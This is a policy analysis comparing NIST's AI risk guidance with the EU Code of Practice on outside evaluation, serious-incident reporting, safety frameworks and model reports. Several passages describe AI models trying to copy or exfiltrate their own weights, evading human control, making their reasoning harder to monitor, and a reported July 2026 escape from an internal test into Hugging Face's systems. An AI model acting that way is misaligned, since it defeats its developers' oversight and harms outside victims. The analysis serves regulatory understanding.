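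The proposed requirements apply to evaluators that developers engage, but not to experts the Commission may appoint to evaluate a model on its behalf.

### CAISI's voluntary testing

In the United States, much of the outside testing of advanced models takes place under agreements with CAISI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often gave it versions with reduced or no safeguards, similar to those evaluators may need under the Code.

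Tom's Hardware reports in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements. The article describes these five companies as all the major American developers, but this omits Meta. It also notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

CAISI would probably meet the Code's definition of independence, because no developer funds it, manages it or controls its conclusions. The definition covers only dependence on the signatory, not political pressure. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, gave up his Anthropic equity to become CAISI's director but lost the job after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic. The AI Office could still reasonably consider such pressure when deciding how far to trust CAISI's results.

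The larger problem is coverage, because CAISI concentrates on national security, especially hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Its tests could support a developer's case on cyber offence and much of the CBRN category, but would be less useful on harmful manipulation and loss of control. CAISI can also test in classified environments, and the developer might be unable to show the AI Office those results.

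A NIST-aligned developer might not have such an agreement at all, since none of the three NIST documents it follows requires one.

The White House has asked for more access. In a June order, it asked developers for a month with advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A month is close to the Code's 20 business days. In September, however, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House hadn't published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Without the text, a European regulator can't tell what the tests cover.

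### The auditor in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that the Cato Institute praised. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as one page long and unenforceable in court, and reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a shift from the government scrutiny in the June order to company self-regulation.

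In addition to an internal team and a board committee, the Accord calls for each company to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended, as quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*. Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has thus publicly committed to at least some outside scrutiny.

The Accord doesn't define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises it for not stating who may carry out assessments or how companies should handle conflicts of interest. She points out that a firm could help design a company's controls and then assess them, or agree to a scope that leaves out major risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules could bring her business, but the wording of the Accord supports her criticism. Business Standard's *US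 AI accord* notes that the Accord also doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method.

The US government had heard proposals for stricter rules before. *Ecosystem requirements*, part of an earlier report by NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, records recommendations that AI auditors should have professional licences, follow ethical standards and undergo independent quality control. One organisation wanted auditors to be liable if they falsely assured the public that a company complied.

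Appendix 3.5 and the Accord also differ in what outsiders examine. Under the Accord, an auditor could confirm that a company's filter blocks 99% of requests for help with hacking, as the company intended, without testing what the model can do if someone gets past it. Under Appendix 3.5, evaluators investigate the risk itself. A company could hire an auditor that meets the Code's definition and ask it to test the model too, but it could honour the Accord without doing either.

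| | Evaluator under Appendix 3.5 | CAISI | Auditor or evaluator under the Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it examines | The model's systemic risks | Capabilities relevant to national security | Whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
| Independence | The Code defines it | Probably meets the Code's definition | The Accord doesn't define it |
| Access to the model | Adequate access, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | Often a version with reduced or no safeguards | Not specified |
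| Basis | A commitment in the Code, with two exemptions | A voluntary agreement with the developer | A voluntary commitment by the company |

### Whether enough evaluators exist

Requiring outside evaluation achieves little if nobody is available to do it. Few people can test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, and many of them already work for AI developers or governments. Experts on loss of control are probably even rarer.

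A rough calculation suggests that the shortage is manageable. Suppose ten providers each release three new flagship models a year, and each model needs a four-week evaluation for each of the Code's four named risks. That is 480 weeks of work for a specialist team, or about 11 teams working 44 weeks a year. In practice, more teams would be needed, because developers often release models at the same time and a team of biologists can't do the work of experts on manipulation, but the number would still be in the dozens. The European Commission has counted more than 70 organisations at an earlier workshop for evaluators, though attendance doesn't show that an organisation is qualified.

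Evaluators' independence may be harder to secure than their skill. With only ten customers in the market, a testing firm that earned equally from three of them would depend on each for a third of its income. Public institutes and universities avoid this problem if they have other funding. Shared methods would help new teams start. The UK AI Security Institute describes guidance for third-party evaluators that builds on NIST AI 800-2, NIST's advice on testing models with benchmarks. NIST's work can therefore improve the external evaluations that the Code requires, though NIST doesn't require them itself.

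The Code already allows for a shortage of evaluators by exempting developers who search for one and fail, and smaller companies can ask the AI Office for support. A shortage therefore justifies some releases without outside evaluation, but not those by a developer that never looked for an evaluator.

### Whether internal testing would satisfy EU law

A NIST-aligned developer that relied on its own testers would meet MEASURE 1.3 but clearly fall short of the Code. It is less clear whether the developer would breach Article 55(1) of the Act, which requires adversarial testing but doesn't state who must do it. Recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. This is one of the better examples supporting Meta's complaint that the Code goes further than the Act.

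The AI Office would probably resist that argument. The Commission's summary of the workshop calls external evaluators a key element in assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and traces their role to the duty in Article 55(1)(b), although that provision doesn't mention them. The same article supports a stronger argument, because it requires evaluations to reflect the state of the art. If most leading developers use outside evaluators, a company that tests a new flagship model only with its own staff will struggle to show that it meets that standard. It would have a much better case for relying on its own staff if the model were small and no more capable than one it had already assessed.

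The developer could correct this without changing how it manages risk internally. It would need to start looking for evaluators at least two months before each major release, pay for tests on all four named risks, and open a programme for researchers afterwards. An agreement with CAISI could cover part of the testing for cyber and CBRN risks, if the developer were allowed to share the results with the AI Office.

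## The texts compared: reporting serious incidents

Outside evaluators will miss some dangers, and others will appear only after millions of people use a model. When a model contributes to harm, a developer that follows either NIST's guidance or the Code investigates and records what happened. The Code also requires the developer to tell the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm. NIST's guidance doesn't specify an authority to notify or a deadline.

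### Incidents in NIST's guidance

Three subcategories of the AI RMF cover incidents. GOVERN 4.3 calls for practices that enable the organisation to test AI systems, identify incidents and share information. Under MANAGE 4.1, the organisation implements a plan for monitoring the system after deployment, which includes collecting user feedback and responding to and recovering from incidents. Under MANAGE 4.3, it tells "relevant AI actors", including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and documents how it tracked them, responded and recovered.

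If a medical chatbot recommended dangerous doses to 30 patients, a developer that had achieved the outcomes in NIST's guidance would have a way to receive the first complaint, staff ready to correct the chatbot or switch it off, and a record of what they did. It would also warn the clinic and the patients. NIST's guidance goes further than Commitment 9 of the Code in this respect, because Commitment 9 doesn't require a signatory to tell victims anything.

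The Generative AI Profile's appendix on incident disclosure defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property. The harm doesn't have to be serious, so a careful company would log many events that EU law doesn't require it to report. The profile also suggests that companies record near misses, review their response to each incident, and decide the minimum information an incident report needs.

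"AI actors" is NIST's term for the people and organisations that play a part in an AI system's lifecycle, and the relevant ones need not include a regulator. A developer could warn its customers three months after an attack, tell no public authority, and still achieve MANAGE 4.3. It could also decide the minimum a report must contain, although the profile gives examples, such as the date, the impact and the people affected. The profile also suggests reporting incidents as the law requires. Like GOVERN 1.1, this is advice to obey the law, and the developer would still have to look up whom to notify and by when in the EU texts.

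NIST had little basis for naming a reporting authority in July 2024 because, as its profile noted, no formal channels for reporting AI incidents existed. A year later, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Since January 2026, California has also required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. A San Francisco developer that follows NIST's guidance may therefore already have a reporting procedure because of state law rather than that guidance.

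### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes, which the law firm Latham & Watkins lists in its briefing on incident reporting:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
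- infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition is awkward to apply to general-purpose models because it refers to AI systems. A model is the trained component inside a system, and another company often builds the rest. If a bank's chatbot leaks customers' records, the bank operates the system that malfunctioned, but Article 55(1) applies to the company that supplied the model.

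The test in Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is whether the involvement of the signatory's model directly or indirectly led to the harm. The model doesn't have to malfunction. For example, a model that correctly follows a criminal's instructions for shutting down a water plant is involved in the result, even if the criminal used it through somebody else's product.

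The Code also sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which isn't among the four outcomes in the Act. It gives as examples cyberattacks and the exfiltration of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. The Code's glossary defines exfiltration as accessing the weights in secure storage or transferring them out of it, whether this is done by an unauthorised person or by the model itself ("self-exfiltration"). A model that accessed the stored weights but failed to transfer them would therefore meet the definition.

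A company that hasn't signed the Code could object that the theft of its weights isn't a serious incident, since nobody has died and no infrastructure has failed. The Code's glossary would give this objection some support, since under it the Act's definitions prevail over conflicting ones. The AI Office could reply that stolen weights are valuable property, or that the theft has indirectly led to harm once the thief uses them. The first reply seems better, because the second would require the AI Office to wait until somebody misused the stolen model. The Commission also found the Code adequate with the theft of weights included as a serious incident.

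The required severity is also uncertain. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* says the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported. Christoph (2026), in *The EU’s Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least*, also finds the criteria partly unspecified. The definition contains no severity threshold for infringements of fundamental rights. Read literally, it could cover a single unlawful disclosure of someone's medical history, and a model with hundreds of millions of users may produce many of those. Signatories are to interpret the Code in light of its aim of managing systemic risk, which would support a narrower reading, but they have no official threshold to apply.

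### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. One example would be a model that tried to copy its own weights but couldn't get past the access controls on the storage. Another would be an attack on a power station that failed because an engineer noticed it in time.

A near miss doesn't start any of the Code's reporting deadlines. The signatory must consider it when identifying systemic risks, and a near miss that undermines the case for the model's safety is a reason to review the Framework or update the Model Report. If a serious incident follows, the signatory must also report any patterns its monitoring has detected and that it can reasonably connect to the incident, which may include data on near misses. The AI Office might therefore learn about 40 failed attempts only after the 41st succeeded, unless the signatory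 had already updated its Model Report.

If companies had to report every near miss, the AI Office could receive thousands of reports about attacks that had no chance of succeeding, because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests. Companies might also look less hard for near misses to avoid having to report them. A NIST-aligned developer would already record near misses under the Generative AI Profile, so the two approaches are close on this point.

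### The deadlines

Under Measure 9.3, the deadline for the initial report depends on the type of harm, and a signatory may miss it only in exceptional circumstances.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report to the AI Office |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Within 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | Within 5 days |
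| A person's death | Within 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | Within 15 days |

Three of these deadlines match those in Article 73 of the Act, which covers serious incidents with high-risk AI systems. The Code adds the five-day deadline. The deadlines are presumably in calendar days, since the Code specifies business days elsewhere, so a developer needs someone who can file a report over a weekend. National authorities also receive the reports where applicable.

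The deadline for reporting a death is longer than the one for a computer break-in, probably because regulators can do more in the first few days about an attack that may still be spreading. It also often takes longer to establish what a chatbot contributed to someone's death.

The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. Suppose hackers break into a freight company on 1 March. On 20 March, the company's investigators tell the signatory that the hackers' code probably came from its model, and on 27 March the signatory's own logs confirm it. The initial report is due on 25 March if the investigators' message counts as awareness, or on 1 April if only the confirmation does.

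The earlier date is safer. The reporting duty applies when a signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the breach, and that phrase would have little purpose if the signatory could always wait for certainty. A vague complaint on social media wouldn't be enough, but a message from professional investigators with the code attached probably would.

After the initial report, the signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report no later than 60 days after that. To resolve an incident, the signatory must take corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks, even if the attack has already stopped. If the developer in the example filed its initial report on 25 March and resolved the incident on 30 April, it would have to send an update by 22 April and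 a final report by 29 June. It would have to keep its records for at least five years from the date of each document or of the incident, whichever is later.

Because the reporting deadline runs from when a developer becomes aware of an incident, a developer seems to gain by not looking for incidents. Measure 9.1 limits this advantage by requiring signatories to review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also make it easier for customers and other outsiders to report incidents, either to the signatory or to the authorities, by telling these groups about any direct reporting channels. A signatory that learned of a widely reported attack two months late would not have missed its deadline, but it would have trouble showing that it had followed Measure 9.1. Another reason to collect information in advance, given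 in Recital (j), is that the evidence is often dispersed and may disappear before the developer hears about the incident.

### The nine items in a report

Measure 9.2 lists nine items of information. The initial report covers the first seven, and the final report covers all nine. The table compares these items with the log of a developer that had carefully followed MANAGE 4.3 and the Generative AI Profile.

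| Item | Would a good NIST incident log hold it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | Yes |
| 2. The harm and the people affected | Yes |
| 3. The chain of events | Mostly, as part of the description |
| 4. The model involved | Yes, if the log identifies the model as well as the product |
| 5. The available material on the model's involvement | Partly, depending on which records the developer kept |
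| 6. The developer's response, taken or planned | Yes |
| 7. What the developer recommends that the authorities do | No |
| 8. A root cause analysis | Partly |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses | Partly |

The developer would therefore have most of the facts for an initial report. It would have to write the seventh item from scratch, because nothing in NIST's guidance would lead it to advise a regulator. In the freight example, the developer might recommend that national cybersecurity agencies warn other companies that use the same software.

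The eighth item would take the most work. The signatory has to describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including users' inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. A reviewer following NIST's guidance might conclude only that the content filter missed the request. The Code would also require the request, the model's answer, and an explanation of how the request got past the filter. A developer that deletes users' conversations after a few days might no longer be able to supply these.

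Two days is very little time to understand an attack on a power grid, but Signatories only have to report to the best of their knowledge and may note that they don't yet have some of the information. However, ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that when a Commission spokesman confirmed in September 2026 that OpenAI had filed an incident report, he stressed that the Act requires such notices to be accurate and faithful about the proposed measures.

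Companies may also fear that a prompt report will be used against them. Under Recital (j), reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, compares this to the EU's data protection rules, under which notifying the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The briefing leaves open whether the principle will hold in practice. The recital doesn't prevent the AI Office from acting on the facts in a report, so a developer that disclosed a missing safeguard would still have to explain why it was missing.

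### The Commission's template

The Commission published a reporting template for these models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, and the Commission intends it as a way to show compliance with the duty in Article 55(1)(c). The template is therefore also useful to companies that haven't signed the Code. The NIST-aligned developer could build its incident log around the same fields so that it wouldn't have to convert its records during an emergency.

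The form seems to lack a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, judging by act legal's remark that one would expect such a field. A developer can easily solve this by writing the status at the top.

The Commission has issued another form for high-risk AI systems, so it's possible to pick up the wrong one. It released that form with draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The guidance explains the definitions and gives examples, but the European Commission (2025) specified that it does not deal with the reporting duty for general-purpose models. The Commission doesn't seem to have published equivalent guidance for those models. Their providers can consult the Article 73 draft to see how the Commission interprets the shared definition, but it doesn't cover how to judge a model's involvement or which cybersecurity breaches are serious.

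More reports would also be of limited use if nobody learned from them. Christoph points out that aviation and drug safety authorities use incident databases to improve their tests, and that there is no comparable system yet for using AI incident reports to improve how developers evaluate their models. Signatories must take incidents into account in their own risk assessments, but a developer may never see what its competitors have reported.

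### Monitoring a model after release

Because a developer can report only the incidents it finds out about, Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to monitor their models for as long as the models are on the market. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from users, offering anonymous reporting channels, searching public forums and known malware for signs of the model's use, and analysing inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories that run their own products on a model must monitor it there too.

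Under MANAGE 4.1, the NIST-aligned developer would do much of this for its own chatbot, and under NIST AI 800-1 it would also watch for misuse. It would be less likely to catch problems in what its customers build, or harm that involves no malicious user, such as when a model starts to evade human control during ordinary office work. Under either approach, a developer can monitor little of what a downloadable model does on somebody else's computer, so it would have to rely on public sources and on what others chose to tell it.

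CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office presented ways that analysing how people use a model after release can support monitoring and contribute to risk assessments. This analysis can complement pre-release tests. For example, a model that refused every request for malware in testing might still write it in small pieces for users who spread their requests over a week. Digital Magazin treats the presentation as making new demands on providers, including systems that record patterns of use as well as errors, but CADE describes only what usage analysis can contribute. Measure 3.5 already required monitoring, and the AI Office doesn't appear to have made any particular method compulsory.

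According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of the office's formal requests for information in August 2026 covered, among other subjects, how providers monitor models once they are available. A NIST-aligned developer that received such a request could answer with its MANAGE 4.1 plan and its records of misuse, but would have to explain how it looked for other kinds of systemic risk.

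### Harm during internal testing

Some of the most serious incidents may happen before a model is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A simulated attack that stays inside the laboratory isn't a serious incident, because it causes none of the harms on the list. The difficult case is an unreleased model that does real damage to an outside company.

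The Act's text provides a good argument that the developer need not report this. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of AI models before they reach the market, and the definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for these purposes before release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore doubt whether the Act applies to the recent test incidents. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but an accidental escape from a laboratory hardly counts as such testing.

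On the other side, the European Commission's *Recital 115*, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, calls for a report if the "development or use" of a model causes a serious incident. According to a Euronews report cited by Hardwareluxx, a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from its test environment and this affects the EU market. That reading would serve the law's purpose, since a break-in harms its victims whether or not the model is for sale. But a recital only helps to interpret the articles and can't override them. "Development" might also refer to further work on a model already on the market.

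Which model caused the harm matters, because the exclusion for unreleased models gives little help to a company testing new software around a model it already sells in the EU. A test can also involve both released and unreleased models. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that the agents in the July attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a powerful, unreleased model, and argues that the case shows a need for better information-sharing requirements. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

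For signatories, Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and recital (a) of the Code includes development before release in that lifecycle. A signatory whose unreleased model broke into a hospital's network should therefore report it within five days, or within two if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted the hospital's operation as critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a company outside the Code must report an incident that involved only an unreleased model. Reporting would still be sensible, because the AI Office will probably hear about the break-in from the victim.

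NIST's guidance is clearer on this point than the AI Act. The Generative AI Profile's definition of an incident expressly includes harm from developing an AI system, so the NIST-aligned developer would investigate and log the break-in whether or not it had released the model.

### Whether a NIST incident log would satisfy the duty

The NIST-aligned developer would do fairly well at tracking and documenting serious incidents, which are two parts of the duty in Article 55(1)(c). Its log would contain most of what the Code requires in an initial report, as well as near misses and incidents during testing.

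A developer that followed only the practices NIST describes could handle an incident competently and warn everyone affected, yet never contact the AI Office. It would breach Article 55(1) the first time it failed to report a serious incident. The developer could argue that the Code demands more than the Act on tiers, organisation charts and outside evaluators, but it could not argue this about reporting, because the Act itself names the AI Office as the recipient.

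A developer that hasn't signed the Code has more freedom on timing, since the Code's deadlines don't bind it. Taking seven days to report a complicated cybersecurity breach might count as "without undue delay" if the developer could explain what it was doing in the meantime. Taking a month would be very hard to defend, because signatories have five days.

The developer could fix the problem in a few weeks. It would adopt the Commission's template, put the four deadlines into its incident plan, and give someone the authority to file a report at any hour. It would also need a rule for deciding which log entries are serious, and contracts requiring its customers to pass on what they learn. Most of the continuing cost would come from monitoring how people use the model and keeping enough records to explain its behaviour.

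## The texts compared: safety frameworks and model reports

The Code requires signatories to work their risk tolerances, organisation charts, test results and incident logs into two documents for the AI Office. The Safety and Security Framework describes how the company manages systemic risk in general, and a Model Report explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable. A developer that follows NIST's guidance writes down most of the same information but decides for itself who reads it.

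### What NIST has developers write down

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), which lists the framework's subcategories, includes documentation in all four functions. Under GOVERN 1.4, the organisation establishes the risk management process and its outcomes through "transparent policies, procedures, and other controls" based on its own priorities. Under GOVERN 4.2, its teams document the risks and potential impacts of their technology and communicate about the impacts "more broadly". Under MANAGE 1.4, it documents the residual risks to the companies that acquire the system and to end users. Other subcategories cover the documentation of test sets, metrics and the risks that the organisation can't or won't measure.

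A developer that achieved all of these outcomes would have extensive documentation. But GOVERN 1.4 doesn't specify to whom the policies should be transparent, and a blog post would probably count as communicating more broadly.

NIST AI 800-1 is more specific. For each practice, it lists documents that could show whether and how the developer carried it out. Before training, a developer that follows the guidance records which capabilities it expects the new model to have, compared with similar models already in use. After testing, it records the tasks, the results, a representative subset of the test data and a description of the method detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the test. Before release, it records why it concluded that it had adequately managed the risk of misuse.

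The document's seventh objective is disclosure. NIST recommends that developers regularly publish transparency reports covering their test methods and results, their safeguards, relevant information about training data, and how they decide on deployment, and that they update these reports with, for example, each major new version of a model. It also recommends sharing more detailed information with other developers and companies in the supply chain. It suggests that developers might share sensitive details only with the appropriate national security authorities. For an American company these would presumably be American authorities, so the company could follow this advice and give the AI Office only the public version.

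### The contents of the Framework

Commitment 1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers the Framework. It contains a high-level description of everything the signatory does or plans to do to assess and reduce systemic risk, as well as:

- the trigger points for lighter tests, with reasons for choosing them
- the criteria for acceptable risk, and the safeguards that each systemic risk tier would call for
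- a forecast of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached
- whether, and by what process, governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed, apart from the results of external evaluations
- who is responsible for systemic risk
- how the company updates the Framework

The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. For example, a developer whose model had reached the invented cyber tier might estimate a 20% chance of reaching the next one by June 2027 and a 70% chance by the end of that year. It would have to give its assumptions, such as how much computing power it expected to have, and explain the uncertainties. It could draw on surveys or on forecasts made with other providers.

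The forecast in NIST AI 800-1 covers what a planned model will be able to do, while the Code's covers when the company will reach a particular risk threshold. A NIST-aligned developer with a release schedule could derive the second from the first fairly easily, at least for misuse. A wrong forecast wouldn't by itself breach the Code, and it would still be useful to the AI Office, which could compare it with what happened and would know roughly when to expect a more dangerous model.

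The Framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the Code's glossary defines as going beyond best practice. An unchanged Framework could therefore stop meeting this standard as research and other companies' methods improve. It is hard to see how every signatory could be ahead of accepted practice at once. Recital (c) softens the standard a little by making the required level of scrutiny proportionate to the risk.

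### The yearly assessment

A signatory must assess its Framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or earlier if it has reasonable grounds to think the Framework is no longer adequate or the company isn't following it. A serious incident with a similar model at another company could provide such grounds.

The assessment has two parts. For adequacy, the signatory considers whether its processes suit its current models and those it expects over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every instance since the last assessment in which it failed to follow the Framework, such as skipping a required test, and explains why. If a failure could happen again, it also makes a plan to prevent it.

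GOVERN 1.5 in the AI RMF also calls for periodic review, but the organisation chooses how often. A NIST-aligned developer could review its process every three years, and could assess whether its policies were good without listing when it did not follow them.

Under Measure 1.4, the signatory gives the AI Office unredacted access to the Framework and to any update within five business days of confirming either. An update counts as confirmed once it has the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The measure doesn't mention the yearly assessment, so the AI Office may not automatically receive the list of failures. The Office can ask for the list, since signatories must keep track of their processes and key decisions to show that they adhere to the Code, but it has to know there is a reason to ask.

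### The contents of the Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out what goes into a Model Report. Measure 7.1 covers the model's architecture, capabilities and tendencies, how the signatory trained it, and how its versions differ. The signatory also describes how people use the model, including any use in developing, overseeing or testing other models. If a signatory uses one model to grade the next model's safety tests, a flaw in the first could hide a flaw in the second. Disclosing that use would show the AI Office where to look for such a flaw.

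The signatory must also supply the model's specification, which describes how the signatory intends the model to behave. It includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions, the topics on which it should refuse to help, and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything). A regulator can then tell whether the model is behaving as the signatory intended.

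#### Reasons for proceeding

Measure 7.2 is the most important of the five. The signatory must justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it used. It must describe how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision. It must also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold.

Suppose the developer in the earlier example released its model only to vetted organisations after the model completed 3 of 10 simulated attacks. Its justification might depend on the vetting and on the absence of better tools for the model. It would then have to state that the justification would no longer hold if criminals obtained accounts through a vetted customer or if a new tool raised the success rate above half. If either happened, Measure 7.6 would require an update, and the developer would have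 trouble arguing that the event didn't matter, because it had already told the AI Office that it did.

Under NIST AI 800-1, developers write down their basis for deployment and plan concrete steps in case later measurements show that their safeguards are inadequate. But the document doesn't call for a list of the assumptions that would have to fail before a developer reconsidered a release, and developers can keep both the basis and the plan private.

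#### Test results and samples

Measure 7.3 requires the signatory to report its evidence, including its estimates of each risk, a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and the risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks. The signatory therefore may not leave out relevant results because they are unfavorable. The report must also explain how the signatory ran and scored each test and, where applicable, how the model compared with people.

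The signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples are more informative than chosen ones because a developer can nearly always find five answers that look harmless. If one answer in five was scored wrongly, five random samples would include at least one such answer about 67% of the time. If one in twenty was scored wrongly, the chance would be only 23%, and the AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing an error. The Code allows for this by requiring signatories to supply a sufficiently large number of samples if the AI Office asks. They must also include any run that materially affects how one understands a risk.

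A NIST-aligned developer would have good records here, because NIST sets a demanding standard by asking developers to describe their methods well enough for others to reproduce them. The AI Office would find such descriptions useful. However, the representative subset of test data may include only the questions, so the developer would have to make sure it also kept the model's answers.

Under the rest of Measure 7.3, the signatory describes every safety mitigation and its limitations, the attackers its security is meant to stop, and the measures it has taken against them. It also outlines how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how later models may differ. The Code recognises that such plans can change.

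#### Outside reports and changes to the risk landscape

Measure 7.4 requires the model report to include any available reports from the external evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators keep control over publication, and a signatory doesn't endorse a report by including it. A signatory must explain its choice of outside evaluators or, if it used none, show which exemption applied.

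Measure 7.5 extends reporting beyond the individual model by having the signatory inform the AI Office of developments that materially change the risk landscape in ways that affect how the Code should work. One example might be a training technique that makes it easier to build a powerful model across many small data centres, which could weaken any rule that relies on spotting large ones. Another might be a design that makes the model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which could weaken monitoring. NIST AI 800-1 encourages companies to share knowledge with one another, but a developer would have a strong commercial reason to keep such a discovery secret, and Measure 7.5 lets the developer disclose it to the AI Office in confidence.

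### Deadlines from first notice to archive

The dates below are for a hypothetical company developing its first model with systemic risk. The company notifies the Commission on 14 December 2026 that the model belongs in this class and releases it on 1 March 2027. The calculation ignores public holidays.

| Step | Rule | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the Framework | Four weeks after notification, and at least two weeks before release | 11 January 2027 |
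| Give the AI Office access to it | Five business days after confirmation | 18 January 2027 |
| Deliver the Model Report | By the time of release | 1 March 2027 |
| Deliver it after a permitted delay | Up to 15 business days later | 22 March 2027 |
| Deliver an updated Model Report | Every six months for the most capable models | 1 September 2027 |
| Assess the Framework | Every 12 months after release | 1 March 2028 |
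| Keep the technical documentation | At least ten years after release | 1 March 2037 |

The company can use the 15-day delay only if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it promptly delivers an interim report. This report must give the reasons for proceeding and any changes to the risk landscape, but it does not have to include the test results. The AI Office could therefore have the company's argument without most of the evidence for up to three weeks while the public is already using the model. This is a substantial concession to companies that finish testing shortly before launch.

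A provider can submit its Model Report on the day it releases the model and still be on time, and the AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the release. In Britain, by contrast, the operator of an offshore oil platform must submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before operations begin. A Model Report contains a similar kind of argument, but the AI Office can object only after reading it, when the model may have millions of users.

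The six-month update applies to a signatory's most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip it if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if the signatory will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. The signatory must still update the report whenever something materially undermines the case for safety, such as a near miss or a better testing method that reveals new abilities.

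If the signatory deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines that case, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before it releases the change. For other events, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. It must then give the AI Office the new version within five business days of confirming it. The AI Office receives every version without redactions, unless national security law requires them. That exception could matter for American companies if US authorities classify some results of tests for cyber or biological risks.

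The ten-year rule in Measure 10.1 applies to detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, which the signatory keeps ready in case the AI Office asks for them. Because the rule directly follows that list, it's unclear whether it also covers the Framework and the Model Report, though a cautious company would keep them just as long. Signatories also keep earlier versions of their general model documentation for ten years under the Transparency Chapter, as reproduced in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial web edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs (Zacherl, 2025). NIST's Generative AI Profile suggests that companies adopt a retention policy for their testing history but doesn't suggest a number of years.

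### What the public sees

The public receives much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level. It need not include the test samples, the safety margin or the conditions under which the developer's justification would no longer hold.

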